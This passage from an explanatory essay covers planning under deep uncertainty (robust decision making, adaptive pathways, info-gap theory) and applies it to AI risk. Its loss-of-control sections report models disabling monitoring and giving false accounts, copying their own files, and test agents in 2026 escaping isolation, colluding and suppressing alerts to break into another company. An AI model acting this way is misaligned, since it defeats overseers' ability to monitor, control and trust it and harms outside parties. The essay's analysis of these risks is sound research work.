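*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) accordingly recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The AI Futures Project would go further and immediately pilot a requirement that companies use 5 to 20 percent of their compute for safety research, so that auditors and companies learn how to run such a system. It also warns that a plan to wait until AI automates programming may fail because the government changes its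 mind, or because AI has already passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it is time to act. Training auditors and testing ways to measure compute cost far less than a pause, and a government needs to do both before it can use one.

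## How can a plan be made to work across many possible futures?

A government that expects to revise its policy later still has to adopt one now. It can choose a robust policy, which performs acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. A policy designed for the future the government considers most likely may fail badly if a different one arrives.

In traditional scenario planning, managers imagine two or three futures in detail and ask how their plan would do in each. Around the year 2000, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, began using computers to test plans against hundreds or thousands of futures, a method they called robust decision making. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

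### Testing a plan until it fails

The method has five steps:

1. List the options, the uncertainties, the relationships that link actions to results, and the measures of success.
2. Fix whatever the evidence settles, and give everything else a range.
3. Run each option through many combinations of values from those ranges. Each combination is one future.
4. Find the conditions in which each option fails.
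5. Redesign the options to cope with those conditions, then search for new futures that defeat them.

Robalino and Lempert's study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies followed this pattern. As Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, the model contained many energy users with different preferences, whose decisions changed the economy and so affected what others did later. The pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide was fixed, while less certain quantities had ranges. These ranges allowed far too many combinations to test, so a search program chose 1,611 to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the choice of policy and held the others at their averages.

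Researchers scored each policy by its regret in each future. Adding subsidies to the tax could beat the tax alone if energy users' preferences varied and either the new technologies gave increasing returns as they spread or people learned about them by adopting them. An official can investigate whether those conditions hold more easily than forecast the whole economy. But holding an uncertain quantity at its average treats it as known, so the final search for counterexamples among the untested combinations is essential.

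When a plan fails in many futures, a computer program can search for what those futures have in common. Suppose a water company's plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. The program starts with the full range of each uncertain condition, such as demand growth or rainfall, and trims away the parts that contain few failures until it finds a small region that contains many. That region might hold 180 futures in which demand grows by more than 2 percent a year and rainfall drops by more than 10 percent. If the plan fails in 150 of them, they account for three-quarters of its failures. The company can then add a water recycling plant and test the revised plan in all 1,000 futures.

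### One climate policy, 100 models

In a much larger exercise, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues asked how quickly the world should cut its emissions when economists disagree about the right model. They built 100 models by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of the damage from warming.

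They treated known and unknown parts of the problem differently:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Held fixed | Warming of 0.87°C by 2006–2015, the formula for welfare, the main discount rate |
| Averaged using probabilities | The uncertain numbers inside each model, such as 93,995 possible settings for one of the climate models |
| Varied without probabilities | Which of the 100 models is correct |

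Analysts sometimes hold a value fixed even though they don't know it. The discount rate was a choice, so Rennels and colleagues repeated their analysis with a higher one. The higher rate generally made the policies less strict, but the main findings still held.

For each model, they found the path of emission cuts with the highest expected welfare. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models and chose one by minimax regret, which selects the path whose largest welfare shortfall, relative to the best path for each model, is smallest. The chosen path reaches full decarbonisation in 2050 and soon afterwards removes more carbon dioxide from the air than people emit. Under this path, warming peaks at between 1.8 and 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels, depending on the model, with an average of 2.2°C. Across all 10,000 pairings of a path with a model, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest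 is 5°C. Each of these peaks is an average over the uncertain numbers inside a model, so the actual warming could be higher.

The path is strict because emitting too much is a worse mistake than emitting too little. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as great. Most of the highest regrets occur in models where warming permanently slows economic growth, because the losses then build up year after year.

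Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path that would be best on average if all 100 models were equally likely. It reaches full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later than the robust path. They conclude that aiming to avoid regret rather than maximise expected outcomes favours faster emissions cuts.

Their own results cast doubt on that explanation. The path they found with the lowest average regret also reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. A path's average regret is the average welfare of the best path in each model minus its own average welfare. The first average is the same for every path, so minimising average regret means maximising average welfare, which is what the slower path does.

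The two paths differ because of which options were considered. Rennels and colleagues chose the path with the lowest average regret from 100 candidates, each designed for a single model. They designed the slower path for all the models together and left it out of the candidates, where it would have had the lowest average regret. To measure the effect of regret aversion, they would need to search all possible paths for the one with the smallest maximum regret. The study gives a good reason to worry more about cutting too slowly than too quickly, but the thirty-year gap doesn't measure the effect of regret aversion.

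### Changing the plan on a trigger

None of the 100 paths changes as people learn more, a limitation that Rennels and colleagues acknowledge. A planner using adaptive pathways instead draws up a sequence of measures and chooses in advance a trigger for switching from one to the next, such as the sea reaching a certain height.

The Thames Barrier has protected London since 1982, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The agency assumed that the sea would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but chose measures it could bring forward or extend if the rise reached 2.7 metres. It could therefore put off deciding whether to build a new barrier. In the meantime it would maintain and raise the existing defences, monitor ten indicators, including the sea level and the condition of the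 walls, and review the plan regularly.

The agency did change the timetable. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for choosing a long-term solution, which should be in operation by 2070. The thirty years between the choice and the opening show why a trigger can't simply be the moment when the old defence stops working. It has to come early enough to allow for construction:

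trigger level = level at which the defence becomes inadequate − (rate of rise × years needed to replace it)

Suppose a sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen by 100 centimetres, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, work must start when it has risen by 70 centimetres. If the rate is 2 centimetres a year, work must start at 40 centimetres. A town that set its trigger at 70 centimetres and then saw the rate double would have only 15 years to replace the wall. It should therefore watch the rate as well as the level. Setting the trigger very low would avoid this danger, but the town might then pay for a new wall decades before it needed one.

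### Working outward from a best guess

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts with a best estimate and a result that the decision-maker requires. The analyst asks how wrong the estimate could be before each option fell short of the requirement, and recommends the option that can tolerate the largest error:

robustness = the largest error *h* for which the option meets the requirement at every value within *h* of the estimate

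The regulator choosing whether to let a technology proceed can use this rule. Her best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent. If she requires an expected utility of at least 40, proceeding meets that target up to a chance of about 5.5 percent, and restricting meets it up to about 7.7 percent. Restricting leaves more room for error in her estimate, so she restricts. If she requires at least 50, the limits are about 4.5 percent for proceeding and 3.8 percent for restricting, so she proceeds. The higher target therefore leads her to accept more danger.

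Critics object that info-gap theory examines only futures close to the best guess. Suppose a town uses one reservoir for both drinking water and flood control. If it keeps the reservoir fairly full, it can cope with changes in rainfall from −10 to +10 percent. If it leaves more room for floodwater, it can cope with changes from −8 to +40 percent. When the best guess is no change, the fuller reservoir tolerates an error of 10 points in either direction, and the emptier one only 8. Info-gap theory therefore ranks the fuller reservoir higher, although the emptier one works over a range more than twice as wide.

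Starting from a single estimate is reasonable if that estimate is probably close to the truth, but under deep uncertainty people have little reason to believe it is. An analyst can partly correct for this by starting from several very different estimates and checking whether the recommendation stays the same.

### Is it enough for a policy to be good enough?

To satisfice is to accept a good enough result instead of insisting on the best. Robust satisficing means choosing the policy that gives a good enough result over the widest range of futures or probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad defend this approach on philosophical grounds, but they aim to open a discussion and don't claim to have settled the matter.

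The policy that looks best under a single best-guess probability may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem, but it evaluates each policy only at the worst of these probabilities, and α-maxmin evaluates it only at the worst and the best. Suppose two taxes perform almost equally well at both extremes, but one does much better everywhere in between. Either rule could favor the tax that does worse in between because it has a tiny advantage at the extremes. Robust satisficing also takes into account how the taxes perform between the extremes.

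That explains why robustness matters, but not why a policy should aim to be "good enough" under many probabilities rather than "best" under many. Mogensen and Thorstad answer with an analogy to elections, in which each admissible probability is a voter and each policy is a candidate. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If the combined policy is then replaced by two versions, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30, even though 60 percent of voters still prefer a tax combined with a subsidy.

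Approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, avoids this problem because voters who like one version of the combined policy will probably approve of the other too. This matters because officials can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

The defence works only if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard, such as a minimum income per person. Users of robust decision making usually define it as low regret, and adding an option can change the regret of all the others. The regulator met this problem when someone proposed rushing ahead without safety checks. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard. They add that a catastrophe is still a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. If runaway warming were already unavoidable, every policy would have zero regret even though the planet would become uninhabitable.

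The argument for a fixed standard is persuasive, but counting the futures in which a policy meets it ignores how badly the policy fails in the others. This is a serious drawback for catastrophic risks. Suppose one policy falls slightly short of the standard in 2 percent of futures, while another causes human extinction in 1 percent and meets the standard in the rest. Counting favours the second policy because it fails in fewer futures. An analyst can avoid this by setting a separate, much stricter standard for extinction, but must then decide how many ordinary failures to accept in order to meet it. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that a voting method that uses no standard of acceptability might be better than approval voting.

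### Who decides which futures count?

How robust a policy appears depends on which futures the analyst chose to test. In the reservoir example, an analyst who considers changes in rainfall from −20 to +40 percent will find that the emptier reservoir works in 80 percent of that range and the fuller one in 33 percent. A colleague who expects a drier climate and considers −20 to +5 percent will find, just as correctly, that the fuller one does better, working in 60 percent of the range compared with 52 percent for the emptier one.

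Minimax regret compares policies by their largest regret, not by how many futures favor them, so a single model can decide the result. In the climate study, the models with lasting damage to growth came from one of the five damage estimates. Extended to 2300, that estimate implies that warming could make cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia thousands of times richer. Rennels and colleagues sensibly capped each country's gains at 500 percent of its baseline output. They also left out most climate tipping points, and including them could have made slow cuts look even worse. Analysts can't avoid such choices, but they can publish them and show whether the recommended policy changes when they add or remove a model.

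Counting futures also reintroduces probabilities implicitly, because anyone who prefers a policy for succeeding in 80 percent of the tested futures is treating those futures as equally likely. Reinforcing the dam, for example, is worthwhile if its annual chance of failure is above 1 in 10,000, a threshold within the engineers' range. Reinforcing is the better choice in 91 percent of the futures if the analyst spaces them evenly across that range by annual chance, but in only 9 percent if the analyst spaces them evenly by return period.

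Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously. Even weights on the probabilities themselves, such as the regulator's 85 and 15 percent, average out to a single probability, which the method was supposed to avoid. They suggest a reply for people who count admissible probabilities instead of futures. On one view of imprecise probabilities, no member of the set is the true one, because the whole set is the correct response to the evidence. So the size of part of the set is not the chance that the truth lies in it. But they admit the reply fails when people count futures, since exactly one future will happen. Many users of these methods also speak of probabilities as "unknown", which suggests they believe a true one exists.

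A fixed standard prevents people from changing the winner by dividing up the policies, but they can still change it by dividing up the futures, and the voting analogy doesn't help with this. It is safer to use the method to find which conditions make a plan fail, then consider whether those conditions are credible and how bad the failure would be. This still requires judging likelihood, but people can do so openly once they know what depends on it.

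### Do the methods improve decisions?

Public agencies have adopted these methods. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making to look for ways to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable to water shortages. Costa Rica used it to evaluate its pledge under the Paris climate agreement. Flood managers in New Zealand and the Netherlands use adaptive pathways. The article calls such uses successful, but some of its contributors work at RAND, where robust decision making began. Adoption also doesn't show that these places made better choices than they would have otherwise.

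Mogensen and Thorstad found little direct evidence on how well robust decision making works. The methods are recent, and many of the policies chosen with them will take decades to show results. The studies they mention examine how people use and perceive the tools, not how their decisions turn out. Long-range forecasts have often failed, but that doesn't show that robust decision making is better than other alternatives to forecasting.

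Researchers could test the methods on the past. They might give two teams only the information available in 1990, ask one to plan from a best forecast and the other to use robust decision making, and compare how well each plan would have worked since then. Such a test would mostly cover ordinary conditions, so it would reveal less about how the methods perform in a catastrophe.

People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on what to do, and testing a plan across many possible futures shows them where their disagreement matters. For example, the managers and officials of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency could see which conditions would leave their customers short of water without first agreeing on the probability of climate change.

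### What has been tried for AI

Strategists have begun to apply similar ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. So far they have mostly written proposals and run exercises with human players, and have rarely used computers to test policies across many futures.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten simulations, run like war games, in which RAND had 119 officials, analysts and other experts respond to a pandemic. In the scenario, someone had accidentally released a virus designed by AI, and governments and other groups were racing to obtain similar weapons. Girven, who worked on the exercises, reports that the team ran 52 sessions using nine different crises in about a year. Such sessions can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to act, which a computer model would probably miss.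 But each group plays through only one course of events, so even 52 sessions can't map the conditions in which a policy fails.

Two RAND strategy papers seek policies that would make sense in many futures, but they support their proposals by argument. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. It calls for a more resilient AI industry and better defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs a stable balance between competing powers before it can build a society in which people keep meaningful control alongside AI.

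*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer to a test. It describes four futures in which accidents and misuse consume a growing share of AI's benefits. In an illustrative chart, a country that gets advanced AI late but has 5 percent lower costs from such incidents eventually overtakes the country that got it first. The chart is not based on data and assumes that costs nearly equal benefits.

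How soon a second country can overtake the leader depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the second country starts five years late. If the leader loses 95 a year to incidents, its net gain is 5 a year and the follower's is 9.75, so the follower catches up about ten years after the leader's start. If the leader loses only 50 a year, catching up takes 105 years. Jackson's case for resilience may still be right, since resilience also protects people from harm, but the promise of overtaking the leader holds only in a narrow set of futures, which is the kind of limit robust decision making is designed to find.

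Other planners use small sets of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes five, based on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead. According to a summary in Think Tank Weekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on forecasting AGI recommends strategies that work across scenarios, with different responses tied to observable triggers.

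*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the full computational method. A software model would generate tens of thousands of futures from combinations of events, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the loss of the island's chip factories and a change of government in Washington. Policy institutes would look for the combinations in which their plans fail and prepare responses. The post's author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance. Gan's study of pacing runs a model of AI development under several different assumptions, but it covers only one developer and a few policies. The post's author also recognises that if many institutes adapt the same model, they may all overlook the same danger.

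Triggers are harder to use for AI than for the Thames. The sea rises slowly and anyone can measure it, whereas companies and governments may hide what their systems can do. The post warns that secrecy could delay a signal until there is no time left to prepare. Rapid progress creates the same problem. If a dangerous ability doubles every six months and safeguards take a year to build, work on them must begin by the time the ability reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. The capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves are useful as triggers only if they leave enough time to build the safeguards.

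## Which features of the risk from advanced AI are known?

Triggers depend on measurement, and some features of the risk from AI are much easier to measure than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, is the widest review of the evidence. It covers research published before December 2025, and parts of it are already out of date.

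### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

In the deploy-or-wait example, outside researchers found out whether the technology was dangerous before the regulator's next decision. AI researchers often can't work that quickly. Early trials of whether AI helps people with steps towards a biological weapon soon went out of date because companies released better models. Companies also keep important information private, and some models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. A government that waits a year may know little more about the systems then on sale. For waiting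 to be of much use, it has to pay for faster studies or make companies share what they know.

The dilemma is sharper for some dangers than for others. Late in 2026, the state of knowledge about three of them is roughly as follows:

| Feature | Cyberattack using AI | Biological weapon made with AI's help | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Observed in real attacks | Advice and design observed in tests, the rest inferred | Parts observed, the full sequence inferred |
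| Outcomes | Familiar: theft, extortion, disrupted services | Familiar: poisoning and outbreaks | Disputed, up to human extinction |
| Size | Records for ordinary attacks, none for the worst | Potentially vast, with no reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |
| Probability | Ordinary attacks are certain, a catastrophic one has no reliable estimate | No reliable estimate | No reliable estimate |
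| Timing | Already happening | Unknown | Unknown |
| Effect of safeguards | Partial | Partial, and mostly untested | Doubtful |

### Cyberattack

Criminals and government-linked groups already use AI to break into computer systems. In November 2025 an AI company reported that one intruder had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in only for critical decisions. In a competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software.

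Researchers have to infer how much AI has added to the total harm. One security company reported that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87 percent in a year, but attacks can increase for many reasons, or seem to increase because detection has improved. Bengio and colleagues think AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money. They think its contribution to data theft has been limited so far.

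Insurers have data on stolen passwords and ransoms, but none comparable on an AI-driven attack that cuts off a country's electricity or closes its hospitals for weeks. They can't tell from ordinary losses how often such an attack would happen or how far the damage would spread, just as people in a valley can't judge the risk of a dam failure from a century of ordinary flood records.

Safeguards are only partly effective. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but attackers can avoid these blocks by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Defenders can also use AI to find the flaws attackers look for and repair them first. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more, which depends partly on who gets the best tools first.

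### Biological weapons

People know roughly what a biological attack could do, but not how likely AI makes it. One AI model outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab procedures. Researchers have also used a biological AI model to design a heavily modified virus, although it infects bacteria, not people.

Turning advice into a weapon would still require materials, equipment and difficult practical work. Experts disagree about how well those barriers would stop a novice. Researchers cannot legally or ethically test the whole process, so they measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble parts of it. Early studies found little or no benefit over using the internet alone, but Bengio and colleagues report a later study that found substantial help. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a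 novice, which is weaker than finding that the models would help.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. To get from the 94 percent figure to a probability of attack, an analyst would also need to know how many people want to make such a weapon, how many of them lack only what AI can supply, and how often they would fail even with AI's help. Governments may have secret information about the first, but no good public estimate exists for any of the three.

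One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, cleaning indoor air and developing drugs effective against many viruses are defences that work whether or not an attacker used AI. A government can therefore judge part of their value from natural outbreaks, before it knows how much AI adds to the danger.

### Loss of human control

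Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to something important, such as a power grid or large amounts of computing power.

An AI system can acquire a harmful tendency without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts by itself) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to its old location. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Researchers have observed this kind of error many times, but they can only infer that a much more capable system might defend a mistaken goal against people trying to correct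 it.

Some of the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control had appeared in laboratories by 2025. In one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In the same study, a model copied what it had been told were its own files to a new server. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks.

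That conclusion may not last. They cited evidence that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR, the research organisation that made the measurement, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. An agent that can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily have a harmful tendency, which is much harder to measure, especially in models that can detect when they are being tested. The third condition is the access people choose to give a system, which a government can regulate without predicting how the system will behave.

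### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The agents had been instructed to hack as part of the test, but nobody told them to leave the environment or attack another company, according to KQED. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

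METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. This resembles reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, and it requires no wish to harm people.

Anthropic and Meta later found that their systems had also broken into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and began reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI said that not every case was a serious breach and that the information its agents had taken from American government websites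 was public, according to a BBC report relayed by 24 Chasa's *OpenAI уведомява*.

Before these incidents, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world and that there was little evidence of AI agents colluding. Both statements were out of date by August. That month, OpenAI wrote that capable agents without proper safeguards could "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026).

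The evidence about safeguards is also worrying. California sued OpenAI in November. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state says OpenAI itself found that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that models became harder to supervise as they grew more capable. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that it had strengthened its safeguards.

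The incidents provide much less evidence about the probability of catastrophe. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. "Losing control" is also milder here than in Bengio and colleagues' usage, because people stopped the Hugging Face attack and could still shut the agents down.

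A count of 80 failures also doesn't give a failure rate. Eighty failures would be 0.8 percent of 10,000 test runs but 0.0008 percent of 10 million. Tests that ask models to hack may produce more break-ins than ordinary use does, and the count leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

Suppose a catastrophe requires agents to break out of a test, defeat every attempt to stop them, and then do irreversible harm on a vast scale. Someone who gave the first step a 10 percent chance in 2025 should now, after the incidents, treat it as certain, which multiplies their estimate of a catastrophe by ten. But if they can only say that the chance of the other two steps together is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10, their new estimate spans that same range. The incidents are a good reason to worry more, but the most important probabilities remain almost as uncertain as before.

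### What experts estimate

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Different groups of respondents answered differently worded questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| Cause and period | Median answer | Average answer |
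|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |

The averages are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high probabilities. The medians are also hard to reconcile. The median probability that inability to control AI causes such a disaster is twice the median probability that AI advances cause one in any way, even though the second category includes the first.

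The dates also depend on how the question is worded. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

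A 2022 forecasting tournament found a different kind of disagreement, between AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The median specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. These surveys all predate the incidents of 2026, and people's answers may have changed since.

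### Are such estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory from which to calculate it, and that neither exists for human extinction by AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and a precise figure can make that judgement look better founded than it is.

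Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record makes a forecast of extinction more credible. Forecasters can show skill on elections because many elections take place, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way. Someone who says 1 percent when the true chance is 1 in a million loses almost nothing on the usual scoring rules, so even a long record may fail to reveal a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They add that when a policy restricts people's freedom, the government owes those people reasons they can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates.

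The survey results support them, since a number that doubles when the question becomes narrower is a poor basis for law. But their argument is strongest against using a single figure for the whole catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues recommend breaking a scenario into causal steps, estimating each with help from trained experts, stating the uncertainty, and updating the estimates after tests and incidents. Regulators could then see which evidence supports each step.

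Suppose between 10 and 100 serious AI-driven attacks on power companies take place each year, between 1 and 10 percent succeed, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 successes cause a national catastrophe. Multiplying the low figures gives one catastrophe in 100,000 years, and multiplying the high ones gives one in ten years. This range is far too wide to decide whether to adopt an expensive policy. But the last step contributes the most uncertainty, so engineers who studied how failures spread through a power grid would improve the estimate more than another survey of AI researchers would.

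Touzet and colleagues note that such methods helped the nuclear and aviation industries become much safer. Those industries can study known parts and past failures, whereas AI developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. Touzet and colleagues therefore also want research into AI that people can prove is safe. Their approach is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor because it replaces some guesswork with evidence, but for loss of control the later steps would still depend mostly on judgement.

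### Uncertain options and unlisted possibilities

Breaking a catastrophe into steps can also hide uncertainty. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if at least one of four barriers holds. Technical limits may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI may have goals that do not lead it to destroy us, or people may detect and disable the systems whose goals would. If each barrier has a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent.

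But the barriers may depend on each other. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be with other AI systems, which will be no help if nobody can give AI safe goals. Grossi supposes that this halves oversight's chance of success, so that it fails 75 percent of the time. The chance of disaster then rises to 9.4 percent. (He calls this an increase of roughly a third, but it is one half.) Both estimates of the chance of disaster come from treating possibilities as equally likely, so they illustrate how much dependence between the barriers matters but are weak evidence of the actual danger.

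Grossi then distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that the model leaves out. The first, **option uncertainty**, is doubt about what a choice will lead to. For example, if a frightening accident led governments to attempt a ban, funding for AI research might disappear. Someone might still build powerful AI later, perhaps largely through AI improving itself, and the methods for overseeing it would then be outdated.

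The effect could be large. Without an attempted ban, the other three barriers leave a 12.5 percent chance of disaster. Suppose that a failed attempt would raise the chance of oversight failing from 50 to 80 percent. An attempt with an even chance of success would still reduce the chance of disaster to 10 percent, but one with a 20 percent chance of success would increase it to 16 percent. Grossi's point means that an analyst has to consider what happens if a ban fails, though it doesn't show that bans are unwise.

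**State-space uncertainty**, or ignorance, is doubt about whether the list of possibilities is complete. Analysts often add a "catch-all" for everything they have missed. If unlisted barriers have a 50 percent chance of saving humanity when the four listed ones fail, the chance of disaster falls to about 3.1 percent. But if the catch-all contains four separate barriers, each with a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance falls to about 0.4 percent. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly give the catch-all a number or even a range, so any overall estimate depends on an assumption about it.

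This is slightly overstated. An extra barrier can only lower the chance that every barrier fails, so a sound estimate for the four listed barriers would still be an upper limit on that chance. But such an estimate is hard to obtain because, as Grossi also observes, unlisted factors may weaken the listed barriers in ways nobody has considered.

### Writing down the missing scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the number of harms that nobody has imagined. It sorts possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Analysts who study only past events miss the first two groups. With advanced AI, people may first have to work out what the damage would be, whereas a regulator worried that a new drug might damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and needs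 to find out how often it happens.

Their method has three stages, which people would repeat regularly:

1. One group writes detailed scenarios, including what causes each disaster and what might limit it.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the results and use them to inform their judgement.

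American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the federal terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, although no such attack had occurred. The estimates had to cover damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

The calculation starts with a simple insurance model, which multiplies the number of events expected per year by the average loss from each to get the expected annual loss. As with the dam, one rare but enormous disaster can add more to the total than all the familiar losses, so an insurer who used only past events could miss most of the expected loss.

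Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to remain independent, presumably so that a story's appeal doesn't influence the estimate of its probability. They think the method can reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency, because underwriters can examine each step of a detailed story. Detail can also mislead people, since adding specific conditions makes a story less likely to come true even when it sounds more convincing.

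The underwriters' figure for an unprecedented event remains a judgement, and however many scenarios they consider, they cannot know how many they have missed. The method more dependably helps companies prepare for specific risks. For example, once someone has described how agents might coordinate outside a test, a company can look for that behaviour and get ready to stop it, even if the underwriters cannot agree on its probability.

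## Does partial knowledge justify restricting AI now?

A company can prepare for an AI disaster without agreeing on its probability. A government that restricts AI has to justify itself to the people who would lose by it. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, offers a justification that needs no precise probability. Tokson, an American law professor, was answering Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

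1. Advanced AI creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction.
2. Nobody can calculate the probability with any precision.
3. When a technology creates such a risk, policymakers should follow maximin and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.
4. Regulating AI reduces the risk.
5. Governments should therefore regulate now instead of waiting until they can measure the costs and benefits.

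Tokson supports the first premise with a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. In the AI Impacts survey, the median reached 10 percent on only one of three wordings of the question. It was 5 percent on the other two, which is still far from trivial.

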